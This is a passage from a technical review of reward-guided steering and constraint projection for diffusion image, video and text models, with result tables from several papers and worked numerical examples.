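| D | −0.2 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

Four draws might give A, A, B and C, so D disappears. The two copies of A continue from the same noisy image, but the sampler adds different noise to each, so they become different pictures. With a deterministic sampler, they would stay identical.

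At the next check, the weight depends only on the change in reward. If the reward for one copy of A has risen to 1.0 and the reward for the other has fallen to 0.7, their weights are exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(−0.4) = 0.67. Over a whole run, the changes add up to the final reward, so an error in an early reward estimate cancels out of the total weight. The output therefore converges to the tilted distribution as the number of particles grows, but with only four particles, a good one that drops out early cannot be recovered.

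For images, Singhal and colleagues based each particle's weight on the highest reward it had reached so far, and corrected for this at the end. This rule produced higher GenEval scores than basing the weight on changes in reward (0.616 against 0.578 on Stable Diffusion 2.1), but the particles were less varied.

The experiments used ImageReward with λ = 10 and resampled every 20 steps of the 100-step denoising process. Each cell in the table gives the GenEval score, then the ImageReward score.

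| Method | SD 1.5 | SD 2.1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | 0.448 / 0.187 | 0.510 / 0.372 | 0.557 / 0.871 |
| One picture, DPO-trained model | 0.467 / 0.343 | – | 0.581 / 0.859 |
| Best of four | 0.524 / 0.737 | 0.617 / 0.888 | 0.635 / 1.236 |
| Feynman-Kac, four particles | 0.546 / 0.898 | 0.629 / 1.006 | 0.649 / 1.298 |

Steering beat choosing the best of four samples every time, but choosing the best of four alone gave 77% to 90% of the GenEval improvement. Steering took 8.1 seconds per picture on Stable Diffusion 1.5, less than half the time of gradient guidance. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, it took 9.1 seconds and scored higher than a single picture from the much larger SDXL, which took 11.5 seconds. Steering also works on models already trained on preferences, and raised the GenEval score of the DPO-trained SDXL from 0.581 to 0.676.

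Steering's advantage over best-of-N is much larger when success is rare. As a safety test, Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model toward toxic language, which it normally produced 0.3% of the time. Best-of-eight raised the rate to 3.7%, while steering with eight particles raised it to 53%. Averaging the reward over several possible completions of each unfinished text, instead of scoring one estimate, raised the rate to 65%.

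Better forecasts also helped with images. The researchers used four particles and gradient guidance to steer a model with no class labels toward chosen ImageNet categories. A classifier's average confidence in the right category was 0.59 when they scored denoised estimates and 0.88 when they trained the intermediate judge on noisy images.

### A better random sampler

Flow-matching models normally use a deterministic sampler, and switching to a random one can reduce quality more than steering improves it. *GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with the image model FLUX. Every method in the table used 400 network evaluations, except generating a single picture, which used 50.

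| Method | Sampler | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture | Deterministic | 0.88 | 0.632 |
| Best of eight | Deterministic | 1.31 | 0.718 |
| Feynman-Kac, eight particles | Ordinary random | 1.19 | 0.638 |
| Best of eight | GLASS | 1.32 | 0.719 |
| Feynman-Kac, eight particles | GLASS | 1.40 | 0.743 |

With the ordinary random sampler, steering performed worse than choosing the best of eight samples. GLASS Flows avoids this problem by adding randomness only once between consecutive checks. It draws fresh noise, then follows a deterministic path to the next, less noisy image.

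Along this path the sampler has two noisy versions of the same clean picture, the image at the start of the stretch and the one it is building. A suitable weighted average of the two keeps all their information about the clean picture and is equivalent to a single image with less noise. For example, averaging two copies with independent noise of standard deviation 1 gives one with noise of standard deviation 0.71. The trained network can denoise this average directly, so the method needs no retraining.

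### Particles with a single ancestor

Repeated copying can leave a set of particles that all descend from one starting point. In the worked example, raising λ from 2 to 10 increases A's chance per draw from 51% to 95%. The chance that all four draws pick A is then 82%. If they do, the picture's layout is settled before the other candidates can improve.

The effective sample size, the usual warning sign, can miss this. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared normalized weights, which comes to 2.7 in the example at λ = 2 and 1.1 at λ = 10. Resampling gives all particles equal weights, so the effective sample size returns to 4 even if all four are copies of A. *Keep the Lineages Alive* (2026) describes this problem in text diffusion models, where resampling can eliminate the only correct line of descent while the effective sample size is high.

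*VASR* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the independent draws. At λ = 2, B should get 1.12 copies on average, but chance eliminates it 27% of the time. Systematic resampling spaces the draws evenly, so each particle gets its expected number of copies rounded up or down, and B always survives. *VASR* builds on this scheme and reports better quality and more varied ancestry on small image datasets and Stable Diffusion. Some loss of variety comes from strong steering itself, since at λ = 10, A would still get at least three of the four places under systematic resampling. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) found in text experiments that particle methods reached high rewards only by reducing the variety of the final outputs.

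### Targets the model rarely produces

Resampling can only choose among particles the original model generates. If high-reward images are very rare, every particle may be poor, and copying the best ones helps little. Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, therefore try several next steps for each particle and favor the promising ones. With four particles and eight candidates each, the toxicity rate in their text test rose from 25% to 39%, but each step required more model samples and reward evaluations.

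*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network that changes the denoising steps themselves. Ideally, this network, called a twisting function, would predict the average of exp(λr) over all pictures that could still result. The particles would then move toward high-reward pictures from the start, and all would end with equal weights.

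The network learns from sampled denoising paths, weighted by reward. A single path with a very high reward could dominate this training, so the method raises the weights to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, for example, weights of 100 and 1 become 10 and 1. The method sets the power so that the new distribution of paths stays within a fixed KL divergence of the current one. This limit defines the "trust region" in the method's name.

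On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the new method scored 0.979 on ImageReward with two rounds of four particles, compared with 0.945 for best-of-eight and 0.930 for Feynman-Kac steering with eight particles. But it scored only 0.601 on GenEval, below best-of-eight (0.670) and Feynman-Kac steering (0.630), and best-of-eight also had the highest HPS score. The extra steering mainly raised ImageReward, the reward it used.

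Wang and colleagues' results also cast doubt on how reliably Feynman-Kac steering beats best-of-N. In their tests, steering with four particles scored 0.718 on ImageReward, below best-of-four's 0.750. Singhal and colleagues had reported 0.898 for steering and 0.737 for best-of-four with the same generator. The best-of-four scores nearly agree, so the difference probably comes from how each team set up the steering.

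Steering can therefore over-optimize a reward even though it never changes the generator. The comparison is cleaner in the GLASS experiments because best-of-eight and Feynman-Kac steering used the same sampler. When Holderrieth and colleagues gave successive noisy images the same correlation as in ordinary random sampling, Feynman-Kac steering raised the reward but lowered the GenEval score for all four rewards tested. With a correlation of 0.4, the setting in the table, both the reward and the GenEval score rose in all four cases. Some of these differences are small, but they show that reward alone is not enough to choose between settings.

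### How accurate the forecasts must be

In *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, Zhu and Lu (2026) calculate how errors in the intermediate scores affect the amount of computation sampling requires. They study language models reasoning in T steps, but the particle algorithm is the same. A perfect forecast at one step equals the average of the forecasts one step later. With an error of ε, the forecast and that average differ by a factor of at most 1 + ε.

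If the error ε is about 1/T or smaller, the computation needed to get close to the tilted distribution grows only polynomially with the number of steps T. For larger errors, the computation that any sampling method needs in the worst case grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). Over 100 steps, this factor is about 2 for an error of 1%, about 575 for 10%, and over 500 billion for 50%.

Polynomial growth can still require many particles. Suppose the forecast is perfect and changes by at most a factor of 2 per step, and the sampler takes 40 steps. Zhu and Lu's formula then guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 from the tilted distribution with 12,800 particles. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theory doesn't guarantee this accuracy with the four or eight particles used in the image experiments. Guiding a single path is worse in one respect, because its bias remains however long it runs,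 unless the forecast is perfect or an accept-or-reject test corrects the bias.

These results concern forecasts of the final reward, which is assumed to be correct. If the final reward is higher for oversaturated pictures, more accurate sampling will reproduce that bias more faithfully.

### Camera paths in video

A filmmaker may want to see a scene from a camera that moves along a specified path. NVS-Solver does this without training by warping the input image to each new viewpoint and using the result to guide denoising. It follows only one sample, so an early error in the path tends to persist. Ouasfi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PartiCam*, add two levels of selection:

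1. The global level runs two particles and resamples them with an aesthetic reward.
2. The local level adds a little noise to each particle, denoises it again in two different ways, and chooses between the results with a camera reward. For this reward, a network called VGGT estimates the camera path from the frames, and the software compares it with the requested one.

Selection starts at iteration 8 of 100, when the estimates become usable, and ends by iteration 40. The researchers avoided gradients because backpropagating through the camera reward and a large video model is impractical. The table shows tests on still scenes with the camera sweeping right. Lower is better for both path error and FID, which measures distance from real images.

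| Method | Path error | FID |
|---|---|---|
| NVS-Solver | 1.56 | 134.0 |
| Restarts without a reward | 1.09 | 117.1 |
| Global resampling only, four particles | 1.03 | 135.8 |
| Local selection only, two candidates | 0.76 | 114.2 |
| Both levels | 0.37 | 103.8 |

Global resampling alone could choose the best of several flawed paths but could not repair them. Adding more selection to the combined method did not always help. Raising the number of local candidates from two to four increased the path error to 0.46, whereas using the camera reward at the global level as well reduced it to 0.28.

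The gains were smaller on nine videos with moving subjects. Steering reduced the path error of the video model CogVideo from 0.98 to 0.81. TrajectoryCrafter, a version of CogVideo trained for camera control, had an error of 0.77 without steering and 0.71 with it, so training reduced the error more than steering did, and combining them reduced it most. Ouasfi and colleagues measured the errors with separate software, not the network used for the reward, which makes it less likely that the improvement comes only from exploiting that network's mistakes.

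### Unusable engineering designs

In topology design, an engineer specifies the loads and supports, and software computes where to place material. TopoDiff, a diffusion model for this task, uses gradient guidance from networks that predict stiffness and detect loose material. It still sometimes generates structures that don't reach their supports or that contain disconnected pieces.

In *Censored Sampling for Topology Design*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) had people mark such faults in generated designs. A session typically produced more than 20 labels in under two minutes, and the full dataset often had fewer than 100. They added noise to the labelled designs and trained small classifiers to recognize valid ones at different noise levels. During sampling, the gradient of the log-probability that a design is valid shifts each denoising step away from designs that people would reject. The support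 classifier is used throughout, but the one for floating material is used only late in sampling because its predictions are unreliable on very noisy images.

Tests of the method covered 100 new combinations of loads and supports, with three designs for each. The share of designs with faulty supports fell from 48.3% to 31.3% after the first round of labels. A second round, on designs from the guided sampler, lowered it to 28.7%. The share with floating material rose slightly to 7.3% after the first round, then fell to 4.7% after the second.

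More than a quarter of the designs still had faulty supports, so an engineer would have to inspect every design. Floating material is easier to deal with because a program can test exactly whether all the material is connected and discard any design that fails.

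## Enforcing exact conditions by projection

Checking outputs and discarding the failures works only if the model produces enough good ones. Projection instead alters an output until it satisfies the condition. If one pixel must be pure white, software can overwrite that pixel. It is harder to satisfy the condition without spoiling the rest of the picture, and to keep the outputs as varied as the condition permits.

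### Projecting after every step

The standard method is projected diffusion, from Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*. The sampler takes a random denoising step and then replaces the result with the nearest point of the feasible set C:

x ← P_C( x + γ s(x, t) + √(2γ) ε )

P_C(z) is the point of C nearest to z, s is the score (the direction in which noisy images become more probable), γ is the step size and ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The experiments used 10 noise levels with 100 steps at each, so one output could need 1,000 projections.

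The method guarantees feasible outputs if C is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of C stays inside C. For example, the condition "every pixel lies between 0.2 and 0.8" defines a convex set. Each point outside such a set has a single nearest feasible point, which standard solvers can find. Because the sampler ends with a projection, its output satisfies the condition even if the network's predictions are poor. On a nonconvex set, a solver that searches downhill may settle on a feasible point that is far from the nearest one, or get stuck before it reaches a feasible point.

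Some nonconvex sets have an easy projection. One experiment generated microscope images of a material with a required porosity, defined as the number of pixels darker than a threshold. The projection sorted the pixels by brightness and changed only those closest to the threshold until the count was right. This set is not convex because the average of two valid images can be invalid. For example, if exactly one of two pixels must be darker than a threshold of 0, the pairs (−1, 0.2) and (0.2, −1) both qualify, but their average, (−0.4, −0.4), has two dark pixels.

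Projected diffusion met the porosity targets exactly, although the training images had very different porosities. A model that received the target as an input produced about equally realistic images but often missed the target. Projecting only once, at the end, visibly damaged the images.

Another experiment generated six-frame videos of a falling object. A formula for gravity gave the object's position in each frame, and after each sampling step the software erased the object and redrew it at that position. The object followed the required path exactly, even under the Moon's gravity, which was absent from the training videos. But the formula supplied the motion, so the result does not show that the model had learned how gravity works.

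Projection had drawbacks in other tests. For animated human figures, it removed all cases of feet sinking into the floor or floating above it. PhysDiff, which corrects motion with a physics simulator, left some violations but came closer to real motion, with an FID of 0.43 to 0.51 compared with 0.71 for projection. Sampling a motion took 682 seconds with projection and 14 without. For paths around obstacles, a nonconvex problem, projected diffusion succeeded in every test on two maps, though success is not guaranteed. A conditional model succeeded 77% and 53% of the time. Projected diffusion took 383 seconds per path instead of 0.6.

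### Feasible outputs in the wrong proportions

Suppose a generator draws numbers from a standard normal distribution, and only 1 and −3 satisfy the condition. The normal density at −3 is e⁻⁴ times the density at 1, so −3 should make up about 1.8% of the outputs if we treat each point as the center of a tiny interval of the same width. Moving each sample to the nearest permitted point sends the 15.9% of samples below −1 to −3. Every output then satisfies the condition, but −3 appears almost nine times too often.

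Projecting onto a convex set causes a similar problem. If the number must be at least 1, the restricted distribution spreads over all such numbers, with an average of about 1.53. Moving each sample to the nearest feasible number instead puts 84% of them at exactly 1.

Projecting after every small random step can reduce this pile-up, because the noise moves samples back inside the set. Zampini and colleagues cite convergence proofs for related samplers on convex sets. But if the set consists of two separate points, small steps cannot move a sample from one to the other, so the share of samples that ends at each point depends on where samples were early in the process.

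Christopher and colleagues justify their method by treating late denoising as movement toward the most probable feasible point. If this were literally true, every output in the two-point example would be 1. That may be fine for a designer who needs one valid structure, but a weather forecaster who estimates the chance of a storm from the share of samples that contain one would get a wrong answer.

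### Where to apply the projection

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe compare three ways to apply a condition during sampling:

| What the solver changes | Where it checks the condition | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy state | Noisy state | The condition may mean nothing under noise |
| Denoised estimate | Denoised estimate | The corrected estimate may no longer look real |
| Noisy state | Denoised estimate | The solver needs gradients through the network |

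A pair of neighboring pixels shows the difference between the last two. Suppose both have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the left one must equal 2. The right pixel should then average 1.8. If the denoised estimate is 0 for both, directly correcting the estimate changes the left pixel to 2 but leaves the right one at 0, which creates an unnatural edge.

If the solver instead changes the noisy state until the network's estimate for the left pixel is 2, the right pixel moves too, because the network has learned that the two are correlated. This effect weakens as the noise falls. The right pixel moves to about 1.9 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but only to about 0.2 when the standard deviation is 0.1. The larger adjustments therefore have to happen early, while the noise is still high.

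### Predict-Project-Renoise

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe's method, Predict-Project-Renoise (PPR), changes the noisy state and checks the denoised estimate. It approximates an ideal correction that would produce the restricted distribution. At a fixed noise level, the ideal correction has two parts:

1. Consider all the feasible clean pictures that could have led to the current noisy state, and draw one according to its probability.
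2. Add fresh noise to that picture to return to the same noise level.

The correction leaves the correct distribution of noisy states unchanged. That distribution comes from adding noise to feasible pictures drawn from the restricted distribution. If the noisy states already follow it, drawing a clean picture recovers the restricted distribution, and adding noise restores the distribution of noisy states. Because Gaussian noise can reach any state, repeating the correction also brings any other starting distribution to the correct one.

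In the two-point example, a noisy state of −1 is equally far from both points. The ideal correction would therefore pick each point in proportion to its original density, which means picking −3 about 1.8% of the time.

For real images, no one knows how to draw from all the compatible feasible pictures. PPR replaces this draw with a single estimate:

1. **Start.** Draw pure noise.
2. **Predict.** Compute the denoised estimate and take an ordinary deterministic step to the next lower noise level.
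3. **Project.** Starting from the noisy state, search for a nearby state whose denoised estimate has the lowest violation score c. The solver takes at most eight iterations.
4. **Renoise.** Take that denoised estimate and add fresh noise at the current level.
5. **Repeat.** Carry out steps 3 and 4 a total of M times, then return to step 2. Once no noise remains, output the result.

Unlike gradient guidance, PPR searches for a feasible estimate and then renoises it. Without renoising, samples would collapse onto a few solutions that the solver tends to find.

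The single estimate introduces a bias that more repetitions cannot remove, and this bias can be calculated for the two-point example. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe add noise without shrinking the clean value, so the noisy state is x_0 + σε and the denoised estimate is x_t / (1 + σ²). A solver that moves downhill from this estimate ends at −3 if the estimate is below −1, and at 1 otherwise. With σ = 1, endless repetition would produce −3 about 0.8% of the time. With σ = 0.5, the share would be 1.4%, but a sample at −3 would move to 1 only about once in 4,300 repetitions. PPR comes much closer to the correct 1.8% than nearest-point projection, which gives 15.9%.

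Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe also prove a general bound on the distance between PPR's distribution and the correct one at a given noise level:

distance ≤ q^M × D + Δ / (1 − q)

D is the initial distance from PPR's own long-run distribution, and Δ is the largest difference between one PPR correction and the ideal one. The number q, which must be below 1, measures how much closer a correction brings two different noisy states. If q = 0.5, four repetitions shrink the first term to a sixteenth of D, but the second term stays at 2Δ.

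The bound assumes that a small change in the noisy state causes only a small change in the corrected estimate. The researchers' measurements on two-dimensional problems supported this assumption. The two-point example violates it, because the corrected estimate jumps from 1 to −3 at one threshold.

### How often PPR meets the condition

The two-dimensional tests used a checkerboard pattern and a curved cluster of points. In each test, the researchers required samples to lie on one of 12 random curves, with a violation score of at most 4 × 10⁻⁶. They scored how well the samples mixed with a reference set, where 0.5 means a perfect match and 0 means complete separation.

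A harder test used the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which describes chaotic waves. Each sample was a complete history of a wave, stored as a 128 × 128 grid. At three moments, the sine of the wave's height had to match that of a reference wave, with a tolerance of 4 × 10⁻⁴. Different heights can have the same sine (such as 0.5 and about 2.64), so a sample can meet the condition at any one moment with the wrong height. The table reports the typical error relative to the reference wave.

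| Method | Feasible, 2D | Match, 2D | Feasible, waves | Error, waves | Time, waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 79.0% | 0.375 | 82.7% | 0.50 | 80 s |
| CPS | 31.6% | 0.373 | 0% | 1.18 | 51 s |
| HDC | 30.3% | 0.375 | 0% | 1.15 | 50 s |
| MMPS | 3.6% | 0.340 | 1.0% | 0.83 | 307 s |
| Projected diffusion | 1.4% | 0.002 | 0.8% | 1.14 | 296 s |
| DPS | 1.0% | 0.279 | 0% | 1.09 | 26 s |
| Trust sampling | 0.1% | 0.124 | 0% | 0.61 | 398 s |
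| DiffusionPDE | – | – | 8.2% | 1.04 | 92 s |

CPS and HDC correct the denoised estimate directly. DPS, MMPS and DiffusionPDE treat the condition as a measurement and follow gradients toward it. Trust sampling makes its corrections through the network, as PPR does, but limits their size.

PPR met the condition far more often than any other method. In two dimensions, that was its only advantage, because CPS and HDC matched the reference distribution just as well. On waves, PPR also had the lowest error. CPS, HDC and projected diffusion produced waves with sudden jumps, like the edge between the two pixels. When the researchers changed PPR to correct the estimate directly, its waves also had sudden jumps, and none met the tolerance.

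Projected diffusion scored low in these tests but perfectly in the paper that introduced it. In that paper's porosity and falling-object tests, the software could compute an exact correction by sorting pixels or moving the object, whereas Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe's tests relied on an iterative solver and a strict tolerance. Their comparison is also hard to interpret because one part of their paper describes projected diffusion as correcting the noisy state and another describes it as correcting the denoised estimate.

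About one in six of PPR's waves still failed. A program can compute the violation score and discard the failures, which would take about 1.2 runs per accepted wave. More solver iterations also help. Averaged over several conditions on waves, 33% of samples were feasible with 2 iterations, 87% with 8 and 96% with 32, while the time per run rose from 39 to 305 seconds. In two dimensions, feasibility leveled off at about 78%, probably because the solver gets stuck at points where no small change reduces the violation.

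Some pass rates depend heavily on the chosen tolerance. Another test required the average height of the wave to stay at zero. The researchers set the tolerance at the largest violation among PPR's own samples, so PPR was certain to score 100%. CPS scored 75%, with a typical violation only about a quarter larger than PPR's. Still, only 0.4% of the true waves passed when stored at the training resolution, so PPR satisfied this condition more closely than the training data did.

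The largest test used Appa, a global weather model that represents each atmospheric state with about 100 million numbers. Appa generated 24-hour sequences in which the state at noon had to match a recorded one. PPR's average forecast of air temperature near the ground had an error of 1.40 K, compared with 1.54 K for MMPS and 3.0 K or more for the other methods. Its wind and pressure forecasts were also more accurate.

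However, PPR's samples varied too little for the size of their errors. For temperature, the ratio of variation to error, ideally 1, was 0.59 for PPR and 0.75 for MMPS. Replacing a random draw with a single estimate could cause this overconfidence. The weather test shows that PPR agreed better with the noon state, but not how often it satisfied the condition, because the researchers set no tolerance.

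PPR needs a violation score with usable gradients, so it suits constraints given as equations or measurements, but not a required number of cats or a program that returns only yes or no.

### Corrections through the decoder

For generators that work in latent space, Zampini and colleagues insert the following correction into the sampling steps:

1. Decode the current latent into an image.
2. Find the nearest image that satisfies the condition.
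3. Compute a loss that adds the distance to that feasible image and a penalty for moving away from the original one.
4. Send the gradient of the loss back through the decoder, and adjust the latent.
5. Repeat until the loss falls below a tolerance.

The decoder's weights stay fixed. The researchers also tried correcting the image and encoding it again, and training a separate network to correct latents, but both methods produced unusable images.

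A corrected latent may still decode to an image that breaks the condition, so Zampini and colleagues' guarantee relies on projecting the pixels once more after the final decoding. The image then satisfies the condition whenever the software can compute this projection. The earlier corrections keep the last change small so that it does not damage the image.

They tested three kinds of condition:

| Condition | What judges it | Without correction | With correction |
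|---|---|---|---|
| Porosity of a material | Pixel count | 31.6% of images within 10% of the target | Exact |
| Response to compression | Physics simulator | Mean squared error of 7.1 | Mean squared error of 1.4 |
| No Mickey Mouse | Trained classifier | Appears in 33% of images | Appears in 10% of images |

Only the porosity condition was enforced exactly. This guarantee holds because sorting the pixels gives an exact projection. Zampini and colleagues attribute it to convexity, but the set of images with a fixed number of dark pixels is not convex. Working in latent space also allowed images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, and the latent models had less than half the FID of projected diffusion.

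### Simulators and learned substitutes

In the compression test, which the researchers describe as video generation, the goal was to generate a cellular material with a given stress-strain curve, which shows how much force the material resists as it is squeezed. Abaqus, an engineering simulator, can calculate the curve for any design but does not provide gradients. Zampini and colleagues therefore ran it on ten slightly altered copies of each design and used the average result to estimate which changes would bring the curve closer to the target.

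Each round took about 30 seconds, and five rounds reduced the error to 1.4, compared with 6.4 for an earlier video diffusion model built for this task. Only 5% of the shapes were physically invalid, compared with 20% for the video model and 55% for the uncorrected model. The simulator checks the real design, so more rounds can in principle bring the curve within any chosen tolerance. But the reported designs still had some error, and a design outside the tolerance still counts as a failure.

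The copyright test used a learned surrogate, a network that stands in for a condition no formula can express. The researchers fine-tuned an image generator on Mickey Mouse and Jerry from *Tom and Jerry*, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier identified an early image as Mickey, the method moved the image's internal features toward those typical of Jerry. Denoising then continued without further correction.

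The classifier was right on about 87% of test images, and Mickey still appeared in 10% of the corrected outputs. Image quality fell slightly, with the FID rising from 61.2 to 65.1. Even an exact solver could not have guaranteed success, because it would only satisfy the classifier, which is sometimes wrong. As with reward models, searching for images that pass the classifier can also lead to images that it misclassifies. A surrogate therefore gives a soft constraint, even when it is used with the same algorithm as a hard one.

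### When the solver stops short

Projection can be inexact in practice even when the feasible set is convex and the formula is known. In *Learning Flow Distributions via Projection-Constrained Diffusion on Manifolds*, Trupin, Ghosh and Jangid (2026) generate two-dimensional flows of an incompressible fluid. As much fluid leaves each small region as enters it, so the divergence is zero everywhere. This condition is linear, so the feasible set is convex.

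Any velocity field v can be split into a part u with zero divergence and the gradient of another field φ. After every denoising step, the software solves Δφ = div v for φ and subtracts the gradient of φ from v, which leaves u. The software solves the equation directly with a Fourier transform if the flow wraps around at the edges, and uses an iterative solver if the flow contains obstacles.

The table shows averages over 2,000 samples. Velocity error is the distance from a reference flow.

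| Method | Divergence, no obstacles | Velocity error, no obstacles | Divergence, obstacles | Velocity error, obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 0.0033 | 0.021 | 0.090 | 0.137 |
| Penalty in training | 0.0021 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.142 |
| Projection | 0.0005 | 0.049 | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| Both | 0.0004 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.084 |

Trupin and colleagues call their samples exactly divergence-free, but none of the average divergences is zero. Without obstacles, the remaining divergence is small and may come from measuring it with a slightly different formula from the one used in the projection. With obstacles, projection only halved the divergence, probably because the iterative solver stopped too early. The training penalty, a soft constraint, helped only without obstacles.

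Projection also more than doubled the velocity error in flows without obstacles, so low divergence did not mean an accurate flow. The researchers explain that projection removes fine detail and shifts samples away from the network's best estimate.

Protein design shows another way that feasible outputs can fail to be useful. Christopher, Seamann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constrained Diffusion for Protein Design with Hard Structural Constraints* against projecting noisy states when the feasible set is nonconvex. Early in denoising, the atoms are far from any sensible arrangement, so a solver can get trapped in a poor solution that later steps cannot repair. They instead correct the predicted clean structure and then add noise again, as PPR does.

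In one task, a new piece of protein had to form bonds of a precise length and angle with a target. None of the roughly 93,000 samples from three existing methods satisfied all the conditions, while every sample from the new method did. But only 21% of the new method's samples had a realistic structure. In a simpler task, which required the protein to stay inside a box and avoid a cone-shaped region, 97.8% of its samples satisfied the conditions and had a realistic structure.

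Some projections have no direct formula, and solvers often compute them with Lagrange multipliers, which act as adjustable prices for violating a condition. Christopher, Cardei and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generative Diffusion Models for Physically Grounded, Robust, and Safe Generation*, use this approach for each projection. If φ(y) measures the violation at y, the solver repeatedly minimizes

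‖y − x‖² + λ φ(y) + (μ/2) φ(y)²

and then raises the multiplier λ by μ φ(y). For example, to project x = 0 onto y = 1, let φ(y) = 1 − y, start with λ = 0 and keep μ at 2. The successive solutions are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and the remaining violation halves each time. A fixed penalty would have stopped at 0.5.

This procedure converges to the exact projection when the set is convex and contains a point strictly inside every limit. Collision-free paths for several robots form a nonconvex set, so the guarantee does not apply. On maps with rooms and narrow passages, the method found valid paths in 100% of cases with three robots, 96% with six and 93% with nine. An earlier method that combines diffusion with classical search found them in about 60% of cases with three robots and 45% with nine.

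### Conditions that hold only on average

Lagrange multipliers can also enforce a condition on the average of many outputs. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (Hadou, Uslu and Ribeiro, 2026) uses multipliers shared by a whole batch of samples, whereas the multipliers described earlier for token generation respond to the running total within one text.

Their main example is a wireless network whose users interfere with one another. Suppose two users each need an average data rate of 1, and the channel can give a rate of 2 to one user at a time. Each allocation leaves one user with nothing, but alternating between the users gives both an average rate of 1. Projecting each sample onto the requirement would fail, because no single allocation satisfies it.

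Let f(x) be a quantity whose average must be at most zero. If the outputs should otherwise stay as close as possible to a generator p, the best distribution is proportional to

p(x) exp(−λ f(x))

This is a tilted distribution with −f as the reward. The multiplier λ takes the place of a fixed reward strength, and the algorithm sets it automatically. After each denoising step, Hadou and colleagues calculate f on the denoised estimates, average the results over the batch and update

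λ ← max(0, λ + η × average of f)

where η is a step size. If the batch violates the condition on average, λ rises and the next denoising step favors outputs with lower f. If the batch has room to spare, λ falls. A single network takes λ as an input, so it needs no retraining when λ changes. The researchers prove that λ ends close to its best value, within a margin that depends on errors in the network and the denoised estimates. They tested the method on a mixture of Gaussians, wireless networks and investment portfolios, but not on images.

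Suppose the generator of stock photographs, which produces watermarks half the time, may produce them in at most 10% of pictures on average. Let f be 0.9 for a watermarked picture and −0.1 for a clean one. With η = 1 and exact averages, λ rises from 0 to 0.40, 0.70 and 0.93 in the first three updates, and approaches 2.2. At that value, exactly 10% of pictures have watermarks, so the condition holds, but someone who downloads 20 pictures still has an 88% chance of getting at least one with a watermark.

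In other cases, every output can miss the target. The black (−1) and white (+1) pixels in the earlier example have an average brightness of exactly 0, so they satisfy a rule that brightness must average 0, even though no pixel is grey.

The average violation is more informative when violations cannot be negative, because good outputs then cannot cancel bad ones. If the average is 0.01, at most 1% of outputs can have a violation of 1 or more. A program still has to check each output to find which ones do.

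## Training video models to obey physical laws

Projected diffusion could make a falling object obey gravity only because its software could redraw the object in every frame. A general video model outputs only pixel colors, with no values for mass, force or speed. Any reward for correct physics must therefore be computed from something software can measure in the pixels, and errors in that measurement become errors in the reward.

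Researchers usually begin with rigid objects. *PhysRVG* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning on collisions, pendulums, free fall and rolling, gives two reasons for this choice. The frames show a rigid object's position directly, and Newton's laws determine its later path from its initial position and velocity.

### Constant acceleration as a reward

Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, turned one consequence of Newton's second law into a reward, in a method called NewtonRewards. Under a constant force, an object's velocity changes by the same amount in every frame. If φ_t is the velocity at frame t, then

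φ_{t+1} − 2φ_t + φ_{t−1} = 0

The left side is the second difference of the velocity. A video doesn't contain velocities, so the researchers use optical flow instead, which estimates how many pixels each part of the picture moves between two frames. A network called RAFT computes the flow, and training penalizes the squared size of the flow's second difference. RAFT is differentiable, so the penalty's gradient can reach the generator's weights.

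A few short sequences show what the rule can detect. Positive numbers mean downward motion, in pixels per frame.

| Motion | Flow in three successive steps | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct fall | 2, 4, 6 | 6 − 8 + 2 = 0 |
| Fall at half gravity | 1, 2, 3 | 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 |
| Object hangs in the air | 0, 0, 0 | 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Object falls upward | −2, −4, −6 | −6 + 8 − 2 = 0 |
| Object stops abruptly | 2, 4, 0 | 0 − 8 + 2 = −6 |

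The rule penalizes jerky motion but does not penalize constant acceleration, even when the value is wrong or zero. A fall at half gravity looks like a correct fall played at 71% speed. Video models often produce slow-motion or static clips, and Ma and colleagues gave LingBot-Video a separate reward to discourage each.

NewtonRewards therefore has a second term, which compares the generated clip with a simulated clip of the same event. V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict hidden parts of videos, converts each frame into a list of numbers that describes its content, and the term penalizes the distance between the two clips' numbers. In practice, this keeps the right object in the picture. Le and colleagues call the term mass conservation, reasoning that an object's appearance hints at its material and so its mass. But mass cancels out of all five motions they study: free fall, horizontal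 throws, angled throws, and sliding down or up a ramp. For example, a freely falling object accelerates at g whatever its mass, and an object sliding down a ramp of angle θ with friction coefficient μ accelerates at g(sin θ − μ cos θ).

### Objects that vanish

The researchers first fine-tuned the open model Open-Sora 1.2 on 50,000 simulated clips, 10,000 for each motion. The model receives a text prompt and the first four frames, and generates 32-frame clips at 16 frames per second. They then trained it further with NewtonRewards and compared its clips with the simulated ones. The table also includes a rival reward from the PISA project, which compares the optical flow of the generated and simulated clips.

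| Training after fine-tuning | Position error | Overlap with correct object area | Velocity error | Acceleration error | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 | – |
| NewtonRewards | 0.096 | 0.127 | 0.263 | 3.04 | 9.75% |
| Without the feature match | 0.106 | 0.117 | 0.274 | 2.53 | 8.10% |
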